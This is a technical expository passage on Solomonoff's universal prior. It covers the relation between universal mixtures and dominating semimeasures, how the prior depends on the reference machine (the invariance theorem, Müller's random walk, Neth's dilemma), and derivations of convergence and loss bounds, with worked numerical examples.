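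M_U makes up for this elsewhere in its sum. Among the monotone machines is one, W, that reads a program for a number i, runs it to obtain i, and then imitates machine i on the rest of the input. If U's code word for W is w bits long, then

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−w) · ξ_U(x) for every string x.

In the other direction, M_U is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears on the list, say at number m. This gives ξ_U(x) ≥ 2^(−K(m)) · M_U(x). The ratio M_U(x)/ξ_U(x) therefore stays between fixed limits, but it need not equal 1. If w were 20 and K(m) were 30, the limits would be about a millionth and a billion. Hutter calls the constant irrelevant, which is reasonable for theorems about the long run but not for finding the probability of a particular short string.

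Repetitions on the list also create differences. A program can list the lower semicomputable semimeasures only with repetitions, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes explicit that the weight of a semimeasure is then the sum of the weights at all its positions. If the unused code word 111 of the toy machine also meant "print 1s forever", the total weight of that hypothesis would rise to 1/2 + 1/8, and the probability of another 1 after a 1 would rise from 0.9 to about 0.917. A mixture that counted only the shortest code word for each hypothesis would still predict 0.9.

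By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, ξ_U is also the prior M_V of some universal machine V, which will usually not be U.

### What dominance leaves open

Some authors define a universal prior by its dominance, without mentioning weights or a particular machine. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), Levin works with a semimeasure that is "largest within a constant factor" among the lower semicomputable ones. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) takes the same approach and calls any monotone machine that produces the chosen semimeasure an "optimal machine".

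Every universal mixture dominates the class, but Wood and colleagues prove that some dominating semimeasures are not universal mixtures. Their proof uses the probability that goes missing when a machine stops printing. For every universal machine U there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every string x of length n,

[M_U(x) − M_U(x0) − M_U(x1)] / M_U(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(n)).

The left side is the chance that the output ends at x, given that it has reached x. This gap lemma sets a minimum for that chance, and the minimum depends on the length of x but not on its symbols.

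The proof uses a machine that cuts off the output of U. It reads a program for a number n, then runs U on the rest of the input and stops once it has printed n symbols. Since U is universal, it can imitate this machine using a code word of some fixed length d. Let n be the length of x, and take any input on which U prints x, perhaps followed by more. If we put the code word and then the shortest program for n before this input, U prints x and nothing else. The added bits multiply the input's probability by 2^(−d) · 2^(−K(n)), so at least this fraction of M_U(x) comes from inputs on which the output ends at x. The constant c is 2^(−d).

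The minimum falls slowly as x grows longer. A number n has a self-delimiting description of roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, so 2^(−K(n)) is never much less than 1/(n · (log₂ n)²). The toy machine, by contrast, loses no probability after the first symbol. For example, M(10) + M(11) = 0.0625 + 0.5625 = M(1). The lemma therefore gives a second proof that the toy machine is not universal.

For the counterexample, Wood and colleagues take any dominating semimeasure δ and alter it at the start:

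- δ′(empty string) = 1
- δ′(0) = δ′(1) = 1/2
- δ′(x) = δ(x)/2 for every string x of two or more symbols

The new function δ′ is still a lower semicomputable semimeasure. It is at least half of δ everywhere, so it still dominates everything that δ dominates. But δ′(0) + δ′(1) = 1, so no probability is missing before the first symbol. The gap lemma requires the prior of a universal machine to have some missing there too, so no universal machine has δ′ as its prior. Since the priors of universal machines are exactly the universal mixtures, δ′ is not a universal mixture either.

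Some monotone machine produces each lower semicomputable semimeasure, including δ′. Young explains that the machine for δ′ cannot be universal because it always begins by printing a 0 or a 1, so it cannot imitate a machine that never prints anything. Young classifies it as optimal but not universal. The toy machine is not optimal, since its prior does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure. It does belong to a wider class than the optimal machines, those that can print any finite string given a suitable input, because its copying instruction can produce any string.

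One can extend the alteration to the first thousand symbols by giving each string of length n ≤ 1000 the probability 2^(−n) and multiplying δ by 2^(−1000) on longer strings. The result still dominates the class, although it gives the first thousand symbols the same probabilities as fair coin flips. But one cannot remove the missing probability at every length, because, by Putnam's argument, no lower semicomputable measure dominates the class.

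Wood and colleagues ask whether the additional properties of universal mixtures help with induction, since the standard convergence proof uses only dominance. They leave the question open. The property in their lemma does not seem to help someone predicting an endless sequence, because a mixture with that property assigns some probability at every step to the sequence ending.

### Replacing the coin flips

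Using a fair coin to supply the input is another choice in the definition of M_U. If each input bit of the toy machine is instead independently 1 with probability 0.9, the code words 0, 10 and 110 have probabilities 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and the copying instruction produces a biased sequence instead of a fair one. M(1) becomes 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.181, and the probability of another 1 after a 1 rises to about 0.955.

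A different machine can undo the change. It reads the biased bits in pairs, replaces 01 by 0 and 10 by 1, and discards 00 and 11. Both 01 and 10 have probability 0.09, so the resulting bits are fair. If the machine then runs the toy machine on these bits, its prior is the original one, with M(1) = 0.625.

Sterkenburg proves a more general result for any computable measure μ that is continuous, meaning that it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. The bits may depend on one another. Universal machines produce exactly the same set of priors from μ-distributed input as from fair coin flips. An individual machine's prior may change under μ, but some other universal machine with μ-distributed input then has the prior that the first machine had under coin flips.

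One half of the proof starts from a universal machine whose input bits are drawn from μ. Each code word selects a machine, which then receives further bits from μ, and that machine's weight is the code word's probability under μ. Sterkenburg uses a fixed-point theorem from computability theory to show that the selected machines still produce every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The prior is therefore a universal mixture, and by the theorem of Wood and colleagues, some universal machine produces it from fair coin flips.

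The other half is to start with a prior and build a machine that produces it from μ. This requires code words whose probabilities under μ add up to the desired weights and, for each code word, a machine that converts the remaining bits into the desired semimeasure, much as the pairing trick converts biased bits into fair ones. Levin had already shown that such a conversion is possible for every continuous computable measure. Sterkenburg then inserts a known universal machine among the selected ones, as in the repair described above.

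The result requires μ to be continuous and the universal machine to be compatible with μ. Continuity excludes cases such as a μ that gives probability 1 to the sequence 000…, where each machine would always receive the same input and produce a single output. Compatibility means that every code word of the universal machine has positive probability under μ. If the first input bit were always 1, a machine whose code word is 0 would never run, and its hypothesis could lose all its weight.

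Sterkenburg later combines these equivalences into a representation theorem, under which three classes are identical: the priors from fair coin flips, the priors from any other continuous computable measure, and the universal mixtures. He also uses the theorem to question whether short programs explain the prior's apparent preference for simplicity.

### Three senses of "unique"

Any two dominating semimeasures in the class dominate each other, so the ratio of their values stays between two positive constants. This applies to the priors of any two universal machines, and to δ′. Predictions can still differ greatly within these bounds. If one prior gives x the probability 0.10 and x1 the probability 0.08, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.04, their values on these two strings differ by at most a factor of 2. Yet after x, the probability of a 1 is 0.8 under the first prior and 0.4 under the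 second.

When someone calls the universal prior unique, the meaning depends on what they have already fixed.

| Sense of "unique" | What is fixed beforehand | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| By definition | The machine U, including its encoding, with fair coin flips as input | Nothing, since each M_U(x) has exactly one value |
| Up to a constant factor | Only that the prior comes from some universal machine or, equivalently, is a universal mixture | The exact values and predictions, although the values under any two such priors stay within constant factors of each other |
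| Not at all | Only that the prior is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates the class | The exact values and predictions, and even whether any universal machine produces the prior |

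## Comparing reference machines and choosing between them

Every universal machine yields a prior, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one machine to another. The usual defence of an arbitrary choice is that it hardly matters in the long run, because universal machines can simulate each other. The theorem behind this defence has a very short proof.

### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal monotone machines, and let c be the length of U's code word for V. Then

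M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_V(x) for every string x.

To prove this, we run U on fair coin flips. With probability 2^(−c), the input begins with the code word for V, and U then imitates V on the remaining bits. Those bits are also fair coin flips, so in that case the output begins with x with probability M_V(x). Inputs that begin differently can only add to M_U(x).

V is universal too, so it has a code word for U, say of length d. Exchanging the two machines in the argument gives a bound in the other direction, and together

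2^(−c) ≤ M_U(x) / M_V(x) ≤ 2^d.

The lengths c and d are called compiler constants because the code words act like compilers, which translate programs from one language into another. Putting the code word of length c in front of a program for V gives a program for U with the same output, so the shortest program for x on U is at most c bits longer than the shortest one on V. Neither constant depends on x. According to *Law without law* (2017), such inequalities motivate the practice in algorithmic information theory of choosing an arbitrary universal machine and defining everything relative to it.

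### How much the constant allows

Under the logarithmic loss used earlier, the theorem means a forecaster who uses M_U loses at most c points more in total than one who uses M_V, however long the sequence. Their individual predictions can still differ a great deal.

We can see the effect on a small scale by swapping two code words of the toy machine from the last section, so that 0 now means "print 01 repeatedly" and 110 means "print 1s forever". The weight of the all-1s hypothesis falls from 1/2 to 1/8, the weight of the alternating sequence rises from 1/8 to 1/2, and the fair coin keeps its 1/4. After a single 1, the probability of another 1 drops from 0.9 to 0.75.

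| 1s so far | Prior of the original machine | Prior after the exchange | Ratio | Next is a 1 (original) | Next is a 1 (after the exchange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.5078 | 0.1328 | 3.82 | 0.992 | 0.971 |
| 10 | 0.5002 | 0.1252 | 3.99 | 0.9998 | 0.9990 |

Neither toy machine is universal, but a similar bound holds because no weight changes by more than a factor of 4. The ratio in the table is a product with one factor for each symbol. The first 1 contributes 2.5, the second 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, and the third about 1.13. Since the product never exceeds 4, the later factors must approach 1. The two forecasters eventually make almost the same predictions, although the probabilities they assign to the whole run still differ by a factor of nearly 4.

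Universal machines can be much further apart. A compiler of 100 bits is about as long as a dozen characters of ordinary text, but it allows two priors to differ by a factor of 2^100, or roughly 10^30. This is enough for one prior to predict a hundred symbols almost perfectly while the other does no better than chance. For data no longer than that, the theorem rules out hardly any disagreement. Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, argues that machines agree only about "sufficiently complex" objects, and that how complex is sufficient depends on the machines.

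### When two priors come to agree

Suppose two forecasters fix their universal machines in advance, and a computable measure μ then generates the data. With probability 1, both forecasters' predictions converge to those of μ, and therefore to each other.

Sterkenburg derives convergence of this kind from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem. If every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under a second measure, then, with μ-probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two measures give to any event shrinks to zero as the data come in. The normalised universal priors meet this condition because they dominate μ. The theorem doesn't say how much data is needed before the difference is small.

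Convergence with probability 1 also allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two different universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. The invariance theorem permits this because differences can cancel. If one prior gives an observed symbol probability 0.6 where the other gives 0.5, and they later swap roles, the ratio of their total probabilities returns to its old value, and this can happen repeatedly.

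The average difference per symbol must shrink, however. With 100-bit compilers in both directions, the ratio after 10,000 symbols is still at most 2^100, or an average factor of about 1.007 per symbol. The exceptional sequences have probability zero under every computable measure, so none of them is computable, because a computable sequence has probability 1 under the measure that predicts it with certainty.

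If someone chooses the machine after seeing the data, there is no bound on how much that choice can change the data's probability. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example with machines that print a string and halt. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses. A simple universal machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its input is 0, and runs U_nice on the remaining bits if its input begins with a 1. U_bad is universal because it can imitate U_nice using one extra bit, yet it gives s a probability of more than 1/2. This is consistent with the invariance theorem because U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad, most of them to spell out s.

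The same freedom affects predictions. Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) connects it with a riddle by Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for the next one. Likewise, ten 0s fit both "all 0s" and "ten 0s, then 1s forever". In an ordinary programming language, the first has the shorter program. In a language with different basic operations, the second may have the shorter program, and Neth sees nothing in the theory that rules out such a language.

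A lemma that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove for interactive environments makes it easy to construct such a prior. Carried over to sequences, it allows us to take any universal mixture ξ, add extra weight to any one hypothesis in the class, and still have a universal mixture. Let ρ be the hypothesis "ten 0s, then 1s forever", and let

ξ′ = 0.001 · ξ + 0.999 · ρ.

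By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, ξ′ is the prior of some universal machine. After ten 0s, it assigns a probability of at least 0.999 to the next symbol being 1. If a 0 comes instead, the weight of ρ falls to zero, and from then on ξ′ makes the same predictions as ξ. But after the eleventh 0, someone can choose another machine whose prior gives high probability to 1s from the twelfth symbol on, so the long-run guarantee applies only to a forecaster who keeps to one machine.

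### Accepting the machine as prior knowledge

Solomonoff came to welcome the dependence on a machine. Solomonoff (2009) describes subjectivity as the personal information from experience that a statistician must put into the system, and calls it a desirable feature rather than a "Bug". In this theory, the statistician puts that information into the reference machine or, equivalently, the weights. A statistician who has often seen alternating sequences can give them a short code word, as the toy machine does after the exchange.

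This view is attractive because experience improves early predictions, and dominance limits the harm if the experience turns out to be misleading. In ξ′, for instance, even a very strong mistaken belief worsens the score by at most log₂ 1000, or about 10, points compared with ξ. But two people with different experience have different priors, and the theory does not determine which of them is right, so this view is much like the Bayesian one to which a universal prior was supposed to be an alternative.

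Young's hierarchical version uses the idea to learn the machine from data. It starts with a "hyperprior", a set of weights over universal machines, and multiplies each machine's weight by the probability its prior gives to each sequence in a collection of separate sequences. For example, suppose the two toy machines start with equal weights and the first sequence is 11. The original machine gives it probability 0.5625 and the altered one 0.1875, so their weights become 3/4 and 1/4. In a new sequence that begins with 1, the probability that the next bit is also 1 is then about 0.88, compared with 0.86 without the earlier sequence.

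Young also bounds the excess loss from not knowing the source. If the hyperprior gives the machine that generates the data a weight of 1/1024, the total excess loss is less than 10 points over the whole collection, or less than 0.01 points per sequence after 1,000 sequences. Since each weighted average of priors is itself the prior of a single universal machine, Young describes the learning process as equivalent to updating that machine, though the starting point still has to be chosen.

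### Short compilers and simple machines

Someone who wants less freedom in choosing a reference machine can restrict which machines are acceptable. Leike and Hutter discuss a suggestion from Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence to accept a machine only if a given reference machine can imitate it with a short compiler. They add that one could also require a short compiler in the other direction. The aim is to exclude machines that have very short programs for very complicated and unusual hypotheses. If U_nice is the given reference machine, the suggestion excludes U_bad, because U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate it. Requiring a short compiler only in the other direction would not exclude U_bad, because U_bad needs just one bit to imitate U_nice.

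The restriction is useful because it limits the total loss from a poor choice, but it does not remove short-run differences. If every acceptable machine must be within 100 bits of the reference machine in both directions, two acceptable machines can be up to 200 bits apart, since one may have to simulate the other through the reference machine. The prior ξ′ would also be hard to exclude, because a short program can describe the hypothesis it favours. Leike and Hutter themselves object that the restriction only moves the problem, since someone still has to choose the reference machine.

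We could try to avoid this by choosing the simplest machine, which has few rules and so little room for a hidden bias such as the one towards s. But Goertzel points out that this leads to a regress, because we need a measure of simplicity to choose the machine, and in this theory the machine is supposed to supply that measure. Using each machine's own measure doesn't settle the choice, because each machine can imitate itself with no extra bits and needs at least one extra bit to imitate any other, so each is simplest by its own measure.

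One could define simplicity physically, for example by calling a program simple if running it takes little energy. Goertzel finds this reasonable in some contexts, but if scientists find the laws of physics by choosing the simplest theory, they already need a measure of simplicity, and the regress starts again. Goertzel instead proposes using several measures of simplicity side by side, which gives up the single ranking that a single prior needs.

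### Müller's random walk over machines

Averaging over all universal machines would remove the dependence on any one machine if something determined the weights. In a 2010 paper, Müller looks for such weights in how easily the machines can imitate one another. U_bad can easily imitate U_nice, but the reverse is very difficult. Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, so a process in which machines imitate each other at random should seldom arrive at one.

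The process is a random walk from machine to machine. Suppose a machine C has read one bit, b. Its behavior on the rest of its input defines another machine D, with D(y) = C(by), and the walk moves from C to D. The walk visits only universal machines. At least one of the two possible bits always leads to another universal machine, and if both do, each has probability 1/2. U_bad turns into U_nice after reading a single 1, while U_nice turns into U_bad only after reading a specific sequence of about a million bits.

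For this to give weights, the walk must have a stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities for the machines that stays the same when the walk takes another step. These probabilities would not depend on where the walk began. Müller proved that no such distribution exists. The proof constructs an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, which behave as follows:

- Mᵢ reads i bits.
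- If all of them are 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine.
- Otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁.

Each machine in the chain is universal because a block of 0s leads to a machine that can imitate everything. The chance of moving up the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂, 7/8 at M₃, and so on. These chances multiply to about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of never returning. In a walk where every machine can reach every other, a stationary distribution can exist only if the walk is certain to return to each machine. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

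A second proof explains the failure better. Suppose we rename the outputs of all universal machines in some computable way, such as by exchanging 0s and 1s. We get the same set of machines back, and they imitate each other exactly as before. A stationary distribution would therefore have to give a string and its renamed version the same probability. Renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, so infinitely many strings would have the same probability, which could only be zero. Laplace's principle of indifference fails on an infinite list of hypotheses for the same reason.

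Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the constants must fail, because different ways of describing the same objects differ by such a renaming. For example, one can record the state of a gas with its particles' positions listed before or after their velocities. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which applies to any method that treats all renamings alike, because someone might have a good reason to prefer one encoding.

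Treating all encodings of infinite binary sequences alike would make learning from data impossible. The simplest changes of encoding swap 0 and 1 at chosen positions, which can turn any string of length n into any other. A measure that gave a string and all its re-encoded versions the same probability would therefore give every string of length n probability 2^(−n). This is the uniform measure, under which the next bit is 1 with probability 1/2, whatever bits came before.

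Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In one of Müller's examples, every machine returns to imitating a fixed universal machine U whenever a fixed string u appears in the input. If u has two bits, the walk returns to the same machine within any two steps with probability at least 1/4, so it cannot escape forever. The resulting weights remove some arbitrary preferences. If the set also contains a copy of each machine with the 0s and 1s in its output swapped, then 10111 and 01000 have the same probability. But the weights depend on u and U, and renaming the outputs of the machines in any such set gives another set that works just as well. Leike and Hutter call the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful".

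### Neth's dilemma

Without a natural machine, defenders of a universal prior have to rely on convergence. They also face the objection that nobody can compute the prior, and usually reply that one can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth quotes Solomonoff's 1997 remark that algorithmic probability, though incomputable, can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems. Neth grants each reply for the sake of argument but argues that the two do not work together.

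Neth assumes that two computable approximations, p and p′, are both proper probability measures, because a forecaster whose probabilities do not add up can be led into a series of bets that is sure to lose. By Putnam's diagonal argument, each measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, but the two sequences may differ. p may then give positive probability to a sequence to which p′ gives zero, in which case the condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem fails.

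Neth then uses a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If p gives positive probability to some event that has probability zero under p′, then p also gives positive probability to lasting polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. For example, let p′ be the uniform measure, and let p put half its weight on the uniform measure and half on the sequence 000…. If only 0s arrive, the probability that the next symbol is a 0 approaches 1 under p but stays at 1/2 under p′. After ten 0s, the hypothesis that all further symbols are 0s has probability 1024/1025 under p and still has probability zero under p′. Before any data arrive, p gives this polarisation a probability of 1/2.

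Sterkenburg points out that for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits on its computation so that the method is an approximation of that machine's prior. By this standard, even the uniform measure counts as an approximation of a universal prior, though it may seem too crude.

Convergence holds for the exact prior, which no person or machine can use. Anyone who predicts with a computable approximation instead can no longer dismiss the choice of machine by appealing to the long run. Even if two people chose the same natural machine, they could approximate its prior in different ways and never come to agree. They could avoid this by accepting only approximations that give probability zero to the same events. But by Putnam's argument, those approximations would all exclude some computable sequence, although the prior was meant to learn every computable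 pattern.

A referee of the paper suggested that a forecaster might hold the exact prior and use approximations only to calculate and report it, just as someone can believe in the exact value of π and calculate with 3.14. Neth accepts that this would avoid the problem if anyone could hold such a prior, but finds it plausible that any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one.

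The dilemma has less force against someone who never claimed objectivity. Neth says that it raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who expect a prior to express personal assumptions. Solomonoff's 2009 position is close to theirs, since he treated the choice of machine as useful information and did not need convergence to make it harmless. But no computable approximation learns every computable sequence, so someone who holds his position must still give up either computability or the ability to learn all such sequences.

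Approximations can still agree despite the dilemma. If two of them give positive weight to the measure that generates the data, both dominate it, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies as before. They can disagree indefinitely only if at least one fails to dominate the true source. The practical question is therefore which sources an approximation should cover and how soon it should learn them. Sterkenburg argues that the theory gives no guidance on this, because it justifies all universal priors equally by a property that every approximation lacks. On this view, the advice to approximate a universal prior amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and examining the assumptions that any computable method has to make would be more useful.

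## Deriving the convergence and loss bounds

Dominance implies that a mixture's predictions converge to those of the true source, and it limits their cumulative error. As before, μ is the true source and ξ is the mixture. Here, w is the weight of μ in ξ.

### From dominance to relative entropy

After data x, the relative entropy between the true prediction and the mixture's is

d(x) = Σ μ(a | x) · ln[ μ(a | x) / ξ(a | x) ], summed over the possible next symbols a.

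The relative entropy between the two predictions is the expected extra logarithmic loss from predicting the next symbol with ξ instead of μ. It is zero if the predictions agree and positive otherwise. The logarithms here are natural, so one point of the logarithmic loss used earlier corresponds to ln 2, or about 0.693.

Let D_n be the expected total of d over the first n predictions, averaged over the sequences that μ might generate. The central bound is

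D_n ≤ ln(1/w), for every n.

The proof has three steps:

1. At each step, take the ratio of μ's probability for the observed symbol to ξ's. The product of the first n ratios is μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ), so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of this fraction.
2. By dominance, ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w · μ(x₁…xₙ). The fraction is therefore at most 1/w, and its logarithm is at most ln(1/w).
3. Average over the sequences. The expected logarithm of the ratio at each step is the relative entropy d, so the expected total is D_n, which cannot exceed ln(1/w) either.

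Bayes' rule gives the same result, because the ratio in step 1 is the factor by which the weight of μ changes when the symbol arrives. The weight starts at w and cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm can rise by at most ln(1/w) in total. Each step on which the mixture predicts differently from μ raises the logarithm on average, and this counts toward that limit.

With the two bent coins from the beginning, w is 1/2 and the limit is ln 2, or 0.693. If the coin that favours heads is the real one, the expected relative entropy is 0.131 on the first toss and 0.099 on the second. The total approaches 0.693 as the weight of the real coin approaches 1.

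The bound holds for every mixture ξ that gives μ a positive weight w, whatever rule sets the weights. The class can be finite or infinite, and ξ need not be computable. The bound also holds for dominating semimeasures that are not universal mixtures, with the dominance constant in place of w. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one reference machine to another, except through the size of w. A later section covers which weights make the bounds smallest.

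### Squared error

Relative entropy is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into errors in the predicted probabilities. Suppose the symbols are bits, and let p be the true probability of a 1 and q the mixture's. A standard inequality states that d ≥ 2(p − q)². On the first toss of the bent coin, p is 0.75 and q is 0.5, so the right side is 0.125 and d is 0.131. If ξ is a semimeasure, its missing probability only makes d larger, and the inequality still holds. Adding up over all steps gives

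expected total of (p − q)² ≤ ½ · ln(1/w).

Solomonoff proved this kind of bound in 1978. For the universal prior, Hutter writes its right side as ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant.

If a source has weight 2^(−100), then ln(1/w) is 100 ln 2, and the expected total squared error over an endless run of predictions is at most 50 ln 2, or about 34.7. Each error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,466. For errors of more than 0.01, the limit is a hundred times higher. Changing to a reference machine that needs a 100-bit compiler for the old one may lower the dominance constant to 2^(−200), which would double these limits.

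A bound on the expected number of errors still allows a small chance of a very large number. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) bounds this chance more tightly by using the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. It proves that the total distance exceeds ln(1/w) + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). For a mixture of proper measures, each error of more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to that total. With c = 20, the chance of more than about 8,900 such errors is therefore below 1 in 20,000. The expected number alone would show only that this chance is at most 39%.

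Since the expected sum of the squared errors is finite, the sum itself is finite with probability 1, so the errors tend to zero. These errors are differences between ξ's and μ's probabilities, and the ratios can behave differently. Hutter proves in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that the ratio of ξ's probability to μ's converges to 1 for the symbol that actually occurs. For symbols that do not occur, the ratio can grow without limit. Suppose μ gives a 1 at step t the probability 1/(2t³), while a second hypothesis gives it 1/(2t²). Under μ, there is a good chance of seeing only 0s. In that case, the second hypothesis keeps a fixed share of the weight, and the mixture overestimates the probability of a 1 by a factor that grows in proportion to t, although both probabilities tend to zero.

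### Wrong predictions

When a forecaster has to name the next symbol instead of giving a probability, the natural choice is the symbol with the highest probability under ξ.

If μ is deterministic, the forecaster makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. Whenever it names the wrong symbol, ξ gave the correct one a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake at least halves ξ's probability for the data so far. By dominance, that probability never falls below w, because μ gives the data probability 1. For a sequence of weight 2^(−100), the limit is 100 mistakes, and it holds with certainty, not just in expectation. The bound does not determine when the mistakes occur. If the sequence consists of a million 0s followed by a 1, the forecaster may well make a mistake after a million correct predictions.

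When the source is random, even a forecaster who knows μ makes mistakes, so we compare that forecaster's expected number of errors, E_μ, with the expected number E_ξ for a forecaster who uses ξ. Hutter's proof covers any finite alphabet, but for bits and a mixture of proper measures we can derive the same result as follows.

Suppose the two forecasters name different bits at some step, and let g be the resulting increase in the chance of a mistake. Then μ gives its preferred bit the probability (1 + g)/2, while ξ gives that bit at most 1/2. The two probabilities differ by at least g/2, so a large g requires a large squared error. Let S be the expected total squared error, counting both bits, which is at most ln(1/w). Let Q be the expected number of steps on which the forecasters disagree. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

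E_ξ − E_μ ≤ √(2 · Q · S).

Whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so Q is at most E_ξ + E_μ. Substituting this and solving for the difference gives

E_ξ − E_μ ≤ S + √(4 · E_μ · S + S²).

The excess grows no faster than the square root of E_μ, so as a fraction of all predictions it shrinks to zero. With weight 2^(−100) and an informed forecaster who is wrong a quarter of the time, the bound is about 905 additional mistakes in 10,000 predictions and about 8,400 in a million.

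### Other losses

Mistakes often differ in cost. Hutter gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses, with these losses:

| | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

The forecaster takes the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the umbrella whenever the probability of rain exceeds 1/8. The action must not affect the weather. For any losses between 0 and 1, let L_μ and L_ξ be the expected total losses from acting on μ and on ξ. Hutter proves that

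L_ξ − L_μ ≤ D + √(4 · L_μ · D + D²), where D is D_n and so at most ln(1/w).

This bound has the same form as the error bound, but with relative entropy in place of squared error. Another of Hutter's examples shows that the replacement is necessary. Suppose taking a precaution brings a loss of 0.1 if no accident happens, and going without it brings a loss of 1 if one does. Accidents in fact never happen, but a second hypothesis, weighted equally with the true one, gives them probability 0.2. The mixture therefore gives an accident probability 0.1. This makes the expected loss slightly lower with the precaution, so the forecaster takes it and loses 0.1. The squared error S is only 0.02, so the error bound would limit the loss to 0.04. The relative entropy is about 0.105, which gives a limit of 0.21.

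The information theorists Neri Merhav and Meir Feder had earlier derived a bound of √(2nD) for n predictions. The table compares the two bounds for 10,000 predictions and a source of weight 2^(−100).

| Loss of the informed forecaster | Hutter's limit on the excess | Merhav and Feder's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | 1,177 |
| 100 | 250 | 1,177 |
| 2,500 | 905 | 1,177 |
| 5,000 | 1,249 | 1,177 |

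Hutter's bound is much better when the informed forecaster loses little, and slightly worse when that forecaster does no better than guessing.

Hutter also applies the bound to gambling. A dealer repeatedly throws one of two dice, one with two black and four white faces and the other with the colours reversed, and chooses between them by a fixed rule, such as the digits of π. Each bet on a colour costs $3, and a correct one returns $5. Someone who knows the rule makes a third of a dollar per round on average. Someone who bets according to ξ has a positive expected total profit after at most 330 · ln(1/w) rounds. For a rule of weight 2^(−100), this bound is nearly 23,000 rounds. It is so large because the average profit is small compared with the amounts won and lost in each round.

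### How tight the bounds are

For deterministic sources, no deterministic predictor can guarantee fewer than log₂(1/w) mistakes in general. If there are 2^n sequences, one beginning with each string of n bits, each can be given weight w = 2^(−n). For any deterministic predictor, one of these sequences differs from the prediction at each of the first n steps, so the predictor makes n = log₂(1/w) mistakes on those bits.

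For random sources, Hutter uses a class with one source for each of the 2^n strings a of n bits. The source's t-th bit equals the t-th bit of a with probability (1 + ε)/2, independently of the other bits. Each source has weight 2^(−n). Earlier bits carry no information about the bias of later ones, so the mixture assigns probability 1/2 to a 1 at each of the n steps.

Let n be 100 and ε be 0.2. Someone who knows a names the more probable bit each time and makes 40 mistakes on average. The mixture gives both bits equal probability at every step. If a consists of 100 ones and a forecaster using the mixture breaks ties by always naming 0, they make 60 mistakes on average. The total squared error S is 2, so the bound on the excess is 2 + √(4 · 40 · 2 + 4) = 20, which equals the actual excess of 60 − 40.

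A predictor that reacts to the data may do better on this source. But any predictor averages n/2 mistakes over all 2^n sources, so on at least one source it makes 50 or more, an excess of at least 10. For predictors in general, the bound is therefore tight to within a factor of 2, and Hutter did not know whether that gap could be closed.

In this example, the bound is tight in terms of S but not in terms of the weight. Each coin has weight 2^(−100), so ln(1/w) is 69.3, and substituting that for S would allow 195 excess mistakes in 100 predictions. The weight limits the total over an endless sequence, and a hundred tosses of slightly biased coins reach only a very small fraction of that limit.

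For some other losses, the excess stays below a fixed limit for every n, with no square-root term. For logarithmic loss, the excess is D_n itself. For quadratic loss, the forecaster names a number y between 0 and 1 and loses (x − y)² if the bit is x. The best choice is the probability of a 1, and using q instead of p raises the expected loss by exactly (p − q)². The total excess is therefore at most 34.7 for our source of weight 2^(−100). The square-root term remains for absolute loss, |x − y|, because the best choice is always 0 or 1, which makes the problem the same as naming the next bit.

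The expected number of excess mistakes can also stay finite if μ's probabilities are bounded away from 1/2. Suppose μ always gives one of the two bits probability 3/4. The forecaster predicts the less likely bit only when ξ is off by at least 0.25, which happens at most about 555 times in expectation. Each such prediction raises the chance of a mistake by 1/2, so the expected total excess is at most about 277, however many predictions the forecaster makes. The general bound allowed 905 excess mistakes in the first 10,000 predictions.

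### What the source has to satisfy

All these bounds assume that ξ dominates μ, but μ doesn't have to be on the list. Hutter points out that it can also be a finite mixture of listed hypotheses, or a source that stays close to one of them. If the total relative entropy between μ and a listed hypothesis never exceeds c, the bound rises by only c. But small differences can add up. If the real coin has a 0.6 probability of heads and the nearest listed coin has 0.61, the total relative entropy grows by about 2.1 every 10,000 tosses, so no fixed limit holds.

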